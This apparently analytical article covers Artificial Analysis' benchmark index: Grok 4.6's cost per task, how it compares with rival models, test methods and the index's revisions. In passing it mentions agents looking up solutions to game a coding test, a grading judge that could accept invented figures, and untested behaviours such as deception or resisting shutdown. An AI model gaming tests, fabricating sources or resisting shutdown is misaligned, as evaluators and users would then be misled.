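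In September, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* put Grok 4.6 at $1.86 per task and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at $1.79. Grok 4.6 cost more even though it used fewer output tokens, 36,000 against 44,000, at a lower price, $6 per million against $10. Its output came to only about $0.22 per task, or 12% of the total. For the index as a whole, then, these figures don't support Artificial Analysis' earlier statement that the output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads". The two models have the same input price, but Sonnet 5's cached price is lower, at $0.20, which is the most likely reason that Grok 4.6 cost more.

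According to its documentation, SpaceXAI doubles all three prices, to $4, $1 and $12, for every token in a request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. A prompt of 199,000 new tokens costs about $0.40, and one of 200,000 costs $0.80. The context window holds 500,000 tokens, so a prompt that fills 40% or more of it is charged at the higher rates.

### How the firm averaged the costs

When Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task in June, it described the figure as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. By August, Artificial Analysis described a weighted average on its home page:

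cost per task = sum of (weight of test × cost of test / number of tasks in test)

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose an index consists of 6,000 short questions at $0.02 each and 220 office tasks at $4 each. The plain average is $0.16, because almost all the items are short questions. If the short questions and the office tasks each get half the weight, the weighted average is $2.01.

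The firm also changed its method on 30 July, and said the change slightly raised the estimates but hardly affected how models compared. The index had more than 8,000 short questions and only 406 agentic tasks, so switching from the plain to the weighted average would have raised the estimates much more. The firm was therefore probably already weighting the costs and changed something else in July.

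The average of $0.84 per task is a poor guide to the price of an ordinary question, because agentic tests made up half the index's weight in August. If Grok 4.6 writes 10,000 tokens to answer an ordinary question, the output costs six cents. The average also depends on the index version. On Artificial Analysis's current version, where agentic tests have 60% of the weight, the same model costs $4.68 per task at the xhigh setting.

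### What the rivals cost

The August announcement gives a cost per task only for Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis published the nearest figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on 24 July, before the change in method, so their August costs were probably a little higher.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | $2.03 | July |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | 62 | $2.75 | July |
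| Grok 4.6 (high) | 61 | $0.84 | August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | $1.19 to $1.43 | Estimate |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 60 | $0.84 | August |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 56 | about $0.40 | Estimate |

Sol cost $1.04 per task when Artificial Analysis tested it in early July. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* gives a later figure of $0.95, which reflects a price cut. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* now lists $4 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output, after cuts of a fifth to the two input prices and a third to the output price. At the higher prices of 12 August, the work that cost $0.95 would have cost between $1.19 and $1.43.

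Sol cost 1.4 to 1.7 times as much per task as Grok 4.6, although its output tokens cost five times as much. After the price cut, the difference fell to 13%.

Kimi K3 had cost $0.95 per task in July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It is unclear why it became cheaper when the new method raised most estimates. Its cache hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache, may have improved.

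The estimate for Grok 4.5 is the roughest. If Theo was right that Grok 4.6 cost about twice as much per task as Grok 4.5, the older model cost about $0.42. *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart of 31 July that fits this estimate, with Grok 4.5 in a group of models costing from $0.40 to $3.

The cost per task could plausibly have doubled even with flat headline prices. If cached input made up 70% of Grok 4.5's bill, the higher cached price alone would raise the cost by 47%. With the 30% increase in tokens that Theo reported, each task would cost 1.9 times as much. SpaceXAI's customers probably paid nearly twice as much per task for a model that scored five points higher on the index.

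### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier of score and cost if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one. Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 there. Among the six models in the table, the test works out as follows:

- Opus 5 is on the frontier because nothing else scores 63.
- Fable 5 is off it, since Opus 5 scores higher and costs less.
- Grok 4.6 is on it. Only the two Anthropic models score higher, and both cost more than twice as much.
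- Sol is off it if its exact score is no higher than Grok 4.6's. If Sol scored 61.2 and Grok 4.6 scored 61.0, both would be on it.
- Kimi K3 is off it because Grok 4.6 scores a point more at the same cost. It would get back on if it were cheaper by a fraction of a cent, which the rounded figures could hide.
- Grok 4.5 is on it as the cheapest of the six.

To displace Grok 4.6 from the Pareto frontier of score and cost per task, a model had to match its score for less than $0.84 or beat it for $0.84 or less. Kimi K3 came closest, needing slightly more than one extra point at the same cost. Sol scored high enough but was too expensive, and even after OpenAI's price cut, its cost would have had to fall another 12%.

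Opus 5 at its high setting was another candidate, because it also scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*. On the office projects of AA-Briefcase, that setting cost 59% as much as the max setting. If the ratio were the same on the index, the high setting would cost about $1.19 per task, so it was probably too expensive as well.

Each effort setting is a separate point on the chart. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*, Grok 4.6 scored 52 at low, 59 at medium, 61 at high and 60 at xhigh, so xhigh is off the frontier unless it cost less than high. A model can also miss the frontier at every setting, as Terra, OpenAI's middle model, did in Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026). For each Terra setting, some setting of Sol or the smaller Luna was either smarter at no extra cost or as smart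 for less.

The frontier includes both very cheap and very expensive models, so being on it doesn't make a model the best buy. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, scored 50 at about $0.028 per task. A company with 100,000 such tasks a month would pay $2,800 for DeepSeek's model and $84,000 for Grok 4.6, and would gain nothing from Grok 4.6's extra 11 points if the tasks were easy enough for both.

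Opus 5 scores two points higher than Grok 4.6 on the index but costs at least $1.19 more per task. The upgrade is poor value for sorting emails, but the extra cost is trivial when the task involves a contract worth millions.

A model just off the frontier can also be the better choice. Kimi K3's one-point deficit is within the margin of error. Moonshot has also released the model's weights, so a company that can't send its data to an outside provider could run it on its own computers.

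### Turns and tokens on AA-Briefcase

A model can cost less per task if it takes fewer turns and uses fewer input tokens. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 completed tasks in about 53 turns and 0.5 billion input tokens "on average", compared with 103 turns and 2.0 billion tokens for Opus 5 at max.

The turns are averages per task, but the token figures must be totals for the whole test. If Grok 4.6 read 0.5 billion tokens in 53 turns, it would read more than nine million per turn, and its context window holds only 500,000. Artificial Analysis lists 91 tasks in the test, each of which a model attempts once. The totals then make sense:

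| | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the whole test | 91 × 53 = 4,823 | 91 × 103 = 9,373 |
| Input tokens per turn | about 104,000 | about 213,000 |
| Input tokens per task | about 5.5 million | about 22 million |

The published cost of Opus 5 confirms this. Two billion tokens cost $1,000 even at the cached price, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an average of $17.79 per task, or about $1,600 for all 91 tasks.

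Grok 4.6 took about half as many turns as the other model and used a quarter of the tokens. This would be expected if both models added text to the conversation at the same rate. A model that takes twice as many turns also has, on average, twice as much earlier text to read at each turn, so its total input is four times as large. The actual ratio of turns is 1.94, which predicts 3.8 times as many tokens.

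Artificial Analysis's announcement doesn't give Grok 4.6's cost on AA-Briefcase, but the token total allows a rough estimate. At the rates for shorter prompts, the input would cost $2.75 per task if all of it came from the cache and $11 if none did. Some prompts were probably charged at higher rates for passing 200,000 tokens, since the average was half that. Even so, Grok 4.6 was very likely much cheaper than Opus 5 at max.

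Opus 5 did better work for the money, though, and it doesn't have to run at max. At high, it averaged 76 turns and $10.41 per task and was rated slightly higher than Grok 4.6. An average of 53 turns also isn't unusually low, since the older Opus 4.8 averaged 55.

### What changes the bill in real use

The firm's calculation uses live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate, but a customer's hit rate may be lower. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so someone who returns from lunch to a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 5 pays about $0.63 to have the model read it again, instead of $0.05. In the example of the 50-turn agent, Grok 4.6's bill would rise from $1.94 to $6.20 without any caching.

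The price also depends on where a customer buys the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Grok 4.6 with a priority tier, which costs more and responds faster, and a "flex" tier, which costs less and is meant for work that can wait.

The harness affects cost because it determines how much text to send at each turn, when to summarise and when to stop. Dubach ran Sol in a mode of OpenAI's Codex that splits a job among several agents. The agents sometimes expanded the plan, checked one another's work and found new reasons to continue. He also tried Kimi K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that cheap tokens don't help if the model needs more retries or never completes the task.

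In August, Grok 4.6 at high generated 53 tokens per second, about the same as Opus 5 at max (52), while Sol at max generated 74, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3*. But Dubach found that Sol at max spent about 146 seconds thinking before answering. He settled on the high setting, which scored four points lower than max at under half the cost.

Artificial Analysis's time per task counts only the time a model spends writing, not the initial delay or other overhead. In September it was 680 seconds for Grok 4.6, which matches 36,000 tokens at 53 per second. The firm gave 434 seconds for Sonnet 5, but that model's 44,000 tokens at 60 per second should have taken about 733 seconds, so it is unclear which model was faster.

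Cost per task also counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) suggests dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success, since a model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. OpenAI, which sells expensive models, makes a similar case for them in *A scorecard for the AI age*.

Suppose a model that costs $0.84 per attempt succeeds half the time, and one that costs $2.03 succeeds 80% of the time. The cheaper model costs $1.68 per success and the more expensive one $2.54. But someone has to check each attempt. If that takes ten minutes of an employee's time, worth $10, the costs per success rise to $21.68 and $15.04. At these success rates, the more expensive model costs less per success whenever a check costs more than $1.14.

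The formula underestimates the cost of using the cheap model, because a model that misinterprets a task will often make the same mistake on the next attempt. It also assumes that the check catches every failure. If a bank's agent refunds the wrong payment and nobody notices, the mistake could easily cost more than a hundred attempts with either model.

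## How the result held up on other tests and later versions of the index

SpaceXAI published nine other test results together with the index score of 61. In those tests, Grok 4.6 was strong at office and legal work but behind its rivals on the hardest programming tests. That weakness hardly affected the index in August, but it matters much more in the current version of the index, on which Grok 4.6 scores 31.

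### Other tests from August

SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with two rivals. The table leaves out the index itself and GDPval-AA, which was part of it.

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 |
| Harvey LAB | Legal work | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Professional services | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
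| CursorBench 3.2 | Coding | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Extended) | Coding | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 56.4% | no figure | 58.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Grok 4.6 beat Sol on five of the seven tests with scores for both models, but beat Fable 5 on only two of eight. The Terminal-Bench result is the most informative because Grok 4.6 had matched the leaders on version 2.1, which the index uses, but on version 3.0 both rivals passed about a third more tasks.

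SpaceXAI says in a note that each rival's figure is the best result the rival had reported or that was publicly available. Because the figures come from several sources, the models may have worked in different harnesses and under different limits, so a gap of one or two points means little. Using each rival's best figure favors the rivals, but SpaceXAI also chose which tests and rivals to show. It left out Opus 5 and included CursorBench, which belongs to the company that helped train Grok 4.5.

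SpaceXAI credits the Harvey LAB figures to Vals, an outside testing company. Strict marking may explain Sol's 2.5%, which is surprisingly low for a model that nearly matches Grok 4.6 on most of the other tests. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and gives credit only for work that meets every criterion and contains no serious fabrication. If Vals marks similarly, one recurring fault could cause nearly all of a model's work to fail.

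Artificial Analysis also ran Grok 4.6 on tests that have never been in the index. In one of these, AA-AnalystAgent, a model uses Python code to analyse spreadsheets and documents, and it gets credit for a task only if all five of its attempts are correct. Grok 4.6 scored 41.3%, or 33 of 80 tasks. If every task were equally hard, that score would mean about 84% of individual attempts were correct and about one in six was wrong.

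### How AA-Briefcase works

AA-Briefcase later became one of the four most heavily weighted tests in the index. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects that each last several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. The model gets source files such as Slack exports, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers. In a project to launch an app, for example, it might have to write a market analysis in one task and a budget that builds on it in a later one.

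Each task is a separate run, and the model isn't given its own earlier work. When a task builds on an earlier one, the firm can give every model the same reference documents, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of the project. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes one of the hard parts of a real project, which is noticing and repairing one's own mistakes weeks later.

The model works offline for up to 500 turns. It can't ask anyone a question, so it has to record its assumptions when it submits its files. Artificial Analysis then grades the files in three ways:

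- A judge checks them against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a forecast uses the right starting figure.
- A judge compares them with another model's files and decides which analysis is deeper and better structured.
- A judge decides which of the two submissions looks more professional.

The firm converts the first result into imaginary matches between models and combines all three into one Elo rating. The judge checking the criteria sees the submission but not the source files. The firm instructs it to accept specific, well-formed citations, so an invented figure could probably pass unless one of the criteria covered it.

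In SpaceXAI's table, Grok 4.6 leads Fable 5 by three points, which means it wins about half of their comparisons. It leads Sol by 75 points, which means it wins about 61 comparisons in 100. Artificial Analysis called Grok 4.6's results consistently strong across all three kinds of grading, but placed it behind "the Claude Opus 5 family", which SpaceXAI's table leaves out.

The firm now rates Grok 4.6 at 1538, but it has changed its scale since August. The new method accounts for judges sometimes preferring the weaker submission. Suppose model A's work is better than model B's in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks the wrong side 5% of the time. A then wins only 86 comparisons, so taking every verdict as correct would underestimate its lead. The change largely preserves the order of the models, so the lower rating doesn't show that Grok 4.6's work got worse.

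### Saturation, contamination and private tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the scores of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 differed by less than one question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says that benchmarks usually last only years or even months. Artificial Analysis had already replaced three saturated tests in January. GPT-5.2 had scored 96.88% on one of them, the mathematics test AIME 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

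Scores on a test can level off well below 100% if some of its tasks have unclear instructions or allow too little time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 corrected problems of both kinds, which suggests that part of the missing 12% on version 2.1 was unattainable for any model.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test material. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions without help, and 20 of the 100 have leaked with their answers. It would fail about eight of those 20 without the leak. If it has memorised their answers, it scores about 68, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the extra points came from memory.

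A private test set makes this much harder, because the tester keeps the questions or the answers secret. The protection isn't complete, since the tester has to send the questions to the lab's servers to run the model, and the lab can still train on similar tasks. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about language models, argues that labs know much better how to raise a score than how to choose one worth raising.

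### Three revisions in under eight weeks

Artificial Analysis revised the index three times between 4 September and 27 October.

| Version | Date | Added | Removed | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | | | just under 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% |
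| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt | 60% |

The last column includes tests with public questions and secret answers. Artificial Analysis said it introduced version 4.2 mainly because it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more private tests "to prevent gaming". It had been working on version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable while labs released major models, but it decided that models were improving too fast for it to wait.

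On 3 September, the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed about as well on the index as GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, on version 4.2, Astra was four points ahead. The timing invites some suspicion, because a tester who chooses tests after seeing the results can end up, even unintentionally, with the ranking people expected. But both changes are easy to defend on their merits, since the firm had published AA-Briefcase results long before Astra came out and GPQA Diamond had clearly stopped being useful.

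GDP.pdf, made by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks about long professional documents and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task. An attempt counts only if it meets all the criteria for its task. Grok 4.6 scored 17.2%, but it may have met most of the individual criteria. A model with an 87% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would score about the same.

AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. An agent has to complete office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. For example, it might have to copy new customers into a sales database and email them, but skip everyone who has opted out. The agent gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but no credit if it breaks a rule. Grok 4.6 does well on this test, scoring 67.0%.

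With version 4.3, Artificial Analysis also moved Terminal-Bench to mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness that never summarises earlier steps. The model therefore has to keep the full record of its work in its context window. That could put Grok 4.6 at a disadvantage, because its window is half the size of Sol's or Opus 5's, but nobody has published a test of this.

Version 5.0 of the index gave equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it the first version with most of its weight on private tests. In FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, agents make a change to real open-source software and are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Because the software is public, an agent might find the actual solution online, so a scanner checks its steps and gives it zero if it looked the solution up. In Terminal-Bench-Science,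 agents carry out 70 research tasks in fields such as biology, physics and mathematics.

### From 61 to 31

The index's weights have changed since August, but the method of calculation is the same, and Grok 4.6's published results again add up to its score.

| Component of version 5.0.2 | Weight | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 1538 (51.9%) | 7.79 |
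| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 19.8% | 2.97 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 2.9% | 0.44 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 46.2% | 4.62 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40.0% | 4.00 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 21.5% | 2.15 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10% | 17.2% | 1.72 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 67.0% | 3.35 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination rate | 5% | 60.3% | 3.01 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 17.2% | 0.86 |
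| **Total** | | | **30.91** |

In August, Grok 4.6 got 24.6 of its 61 points from Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR, scoring above 80% on each. The index no longer includes those tests. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science now make up 30% of its weight, and Grok 4.6 gets only 3.4 points from them combined.

Several old tests have direct successors, which makes the change in difficulty easy to see.

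| Older test | Result | Newer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 17.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.1% | HLE-Diamond | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (SpaceXAI's figure, at high) | 61.3% | FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.8% |
| CritPt | 19.7% | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40.0% |

Grok 4.6 itself didn't get worse. It still passes 88.0% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one fewer out of 267 than at launch. It passes 17.2% (34 of 198) on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 2.9% (6 of 210) on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has no predecessor in the index.

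The two versions of Humanity's Last Exam differ in content as well as difficulty. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 revised questions, 272 of them with images, while the firm used only text questions from the older test. The firm warns against comparing the scores directly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October.

Scores on CritPt rose instead, even though the new version leaves out the 30 easiest problems, which seven leading models had solved every time. The remaining problems were revised, and models can now run Python code while they work. Running code would help a lot if a model understands the physics but makes mistakes in long calculations.

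The change in effort setting explains little of the fall from 61 to 31. The first score was at high effort and the second at xhigh, but the two settings tied at 44 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The new tasks are also much longer. Artificial Analysis reports that Grok 4.6 used 4.55 billion input tokens to complete version 5.0.2, about 57 for every output token. This helps explain why its cost per task rose from $0.84 to $4.68.

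### Whether the August order survived

Grok 4.6's score fell from 61 to 31, but its rank would not have dropped if its rivals' scores fell as far. Version 4.3 of the index is the best one for comparing them, because Artificial Analysis scored all five leading August models on it.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | 62 | 50 | no total |
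| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | 47 | no total |
| Grok 4.6 (high; xhigh on version 5) | 61 | 44 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 60 | 44 | no total |

The models stayed in the same order, but Grok 4.6 was no longer tied with Sol. It fell by 17 points, more than any of the others, which left it three points behind Sol and level with Kimi K3.

Terminal-Bench could account for Sol's entire lead. On version 4.0, Sol passes 40% of the tasks and Grok 4.6 passes 17.2%. Coding made up 20% of the index, split between Terminal-Bench and SciCode. If Terminal-Bench still had two-thirds of the coding weight, as it did in August, it added three index points to Sol's lead. The index also dropped 𝜏³-Banking, a test on which only one model had beaten Grok 4.6.

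Grok 4.6 also soon lost its place on the Pareto frontier of score and cost. On 4 September, the firm listed four labs on that frontier, and SpaceXAI was not among them. On version 4.3, Sol at its xhigh setting scored 44 points, the same as Grok 4.6 at high, but cost $1.18 per task instead of $1.86.

The only complete comparison on version 5 is with Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis gives 44 points at a cost of $11.82 per task. Its lead over Grok 4.6 has grown from two points in August to seven on version 4.3 and 13 on version 5, although neither model has changed. Part of the reason is that version 5 spreads scores out more in general. For example, the gap between the best open-weights model and the overall leader grew from three points to 12.

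Artificial Analysis gives no version 5 total for Sol, but it has published Sol's results on six of the nine tests.

| Test | Weight | Private | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Yes | 1538 | 1479 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Yes | 40% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | 17% | 40% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | No | 17% | 27% |
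| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 3% | 22% |

Sol leads Grok 4.6 by 6.4 index points on the tests covered by these Artificial Analysis figures, which make up 60% of the index's weight. To score only 31 overall, Sol would have to average about 16% on the remaining components, where Grok 4.6 averages 32%. If the two were equal there, Sol would score about 37. The gaps on the two Terminal-Bench tests are each at least three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on CritPt is much less certain, because that test now has only 40 problems.

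The table also gives some evidence that contamination, meaning training on public test questions, did not inflate Grok 4.6's August score. If it had, Grok 4.6 should do worse against Sol on private tests than on public ones, but it beats Sol on two of the three private tests and loses on all three public ones. Contamination could still explain why Grok 4.6 kept up with the leaders on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. More likely, that version was too easy to show how far behind it was, especially since version 3.0 had already shown a gap in August.

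Fable 5 is almost certainly still ahead of Grok 4.6 on version 5. Artificial Analysis' Portuguese page on it, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, gives no version 5 total, but the firm's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a score of 50 for its successor. The two Fable models were only three points apart on version 4.3, and that gap would have to grow to 20 for Fable 5 to fall below Grok 4.6.

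The comparison with Kimi K3 remains open. Artificial Analysis has scored it on version 5 only at the low setting, where it gets 17.

### Comparing models across versions

The firm rescored only some of the older models, so version 5 can't show progress over several years. The website Globaia therefore switched its chart of the AI race from the index to a capability index from Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis launched its own solution, the Progress Index, together with version 5. It puts models on one scale even if they came out years apart and took different tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index for most charts that run over time.

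The method behind it is item response theory, which comes from school and university testing. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and estimates both together from all the available results. In a common version of the formula, the chance that a model with ability *θ* succeeds on a test with difficulty *d* is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Two tests can be compared if enough models took both.

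The two Groks show how this works. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.6 passes 88.0% and Grok 4.5 passes 81.6%, which gives odds of success of 7.3 to 1 and 4.4 to 1. The newer model's odds are about 1.7 times as good. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two pass 17.2% and 11%, and the newer model's odds are again about 1.7 times as good. Both models' odds fell by a factor of about 35 from the old test to the new one. The simplest explanation is that the test became harder and the difference between the models stayed the same. (So close a match is partly luck, with only 66 tasks in the new test.)

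Sol doesn't fit this pattern. Its odds of solving a task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are more than three times Grok 4.6's. If the same ratio held on version 2.1, Sol would score about 96% there, well above Grok 4.6's 88.4%, which was level with the leaders. A single ability number can't capture a model that is ordinary on easy tasks and much better on hard ones, nor can it fully reflect a saturated test on which faulty tasks limit every model's score.

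Epoch AI's similar index has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points as new models and tests are added.

### Grok 4.7 and the new leaders

The day after Grok 4.6 came out, Axios reported Musk's forecast that Grok 4.7 would follow in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". That meant a release by about 10 September. Artificial Analysis published its results for Grok 4.7 on 21 September, so the model was probably a week or two late.

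Grok 4.7 can't have scored more than 50 when version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Musk's forecast could still be right in a narrow sense. The best model on sale when he made it was Opus 5, which now scores 44, so Grok 4.7 would have beaten it with a score of 45 to 50. But by the time the Grok 4.7 results came out, rivals had released better models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Opus 5.5 took first place a day later, on 22 September.

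Opus 5.5 led the 27 October ranking with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24 points more than Grok 4.6 and cost $1.27 per task, about a quarter as much.

Grok 4.6 was joint third in August. It now counts as "below average" among models that cost more than $1 per million tokens, whose median score is 43 or 44.

### What none of the versions measure

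The index covers mainly text, and only in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. Another of its tests, AA-PersonalityBench, looks at how models write and ranks each model against all the others from 1 to 100. Grok 4.6 gets 78 for transparency, which covers truthfulness, admitting uncertainty and not flattering the user. It gets only 16 for organising its answers well.

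No version of the index tests whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, deceives its users or resists being shut down. The two closest components reward careful behaviour. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit to an agent that breaks a business rule, and the non-hallucination rate rewards a model for declining to answer when it doesn't have the answer. A model could do well on both and still give dangerous advice when asked.

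SpaceXAI's release post has three short paragraphs about safety. The company wrote that it had "improved and calibrated" the model's safeguards and run its widest set of pre-release tests so far, with further testing by third parties. It also wanted the safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing security flaws. The post doesn't include any test results or name the third parties.
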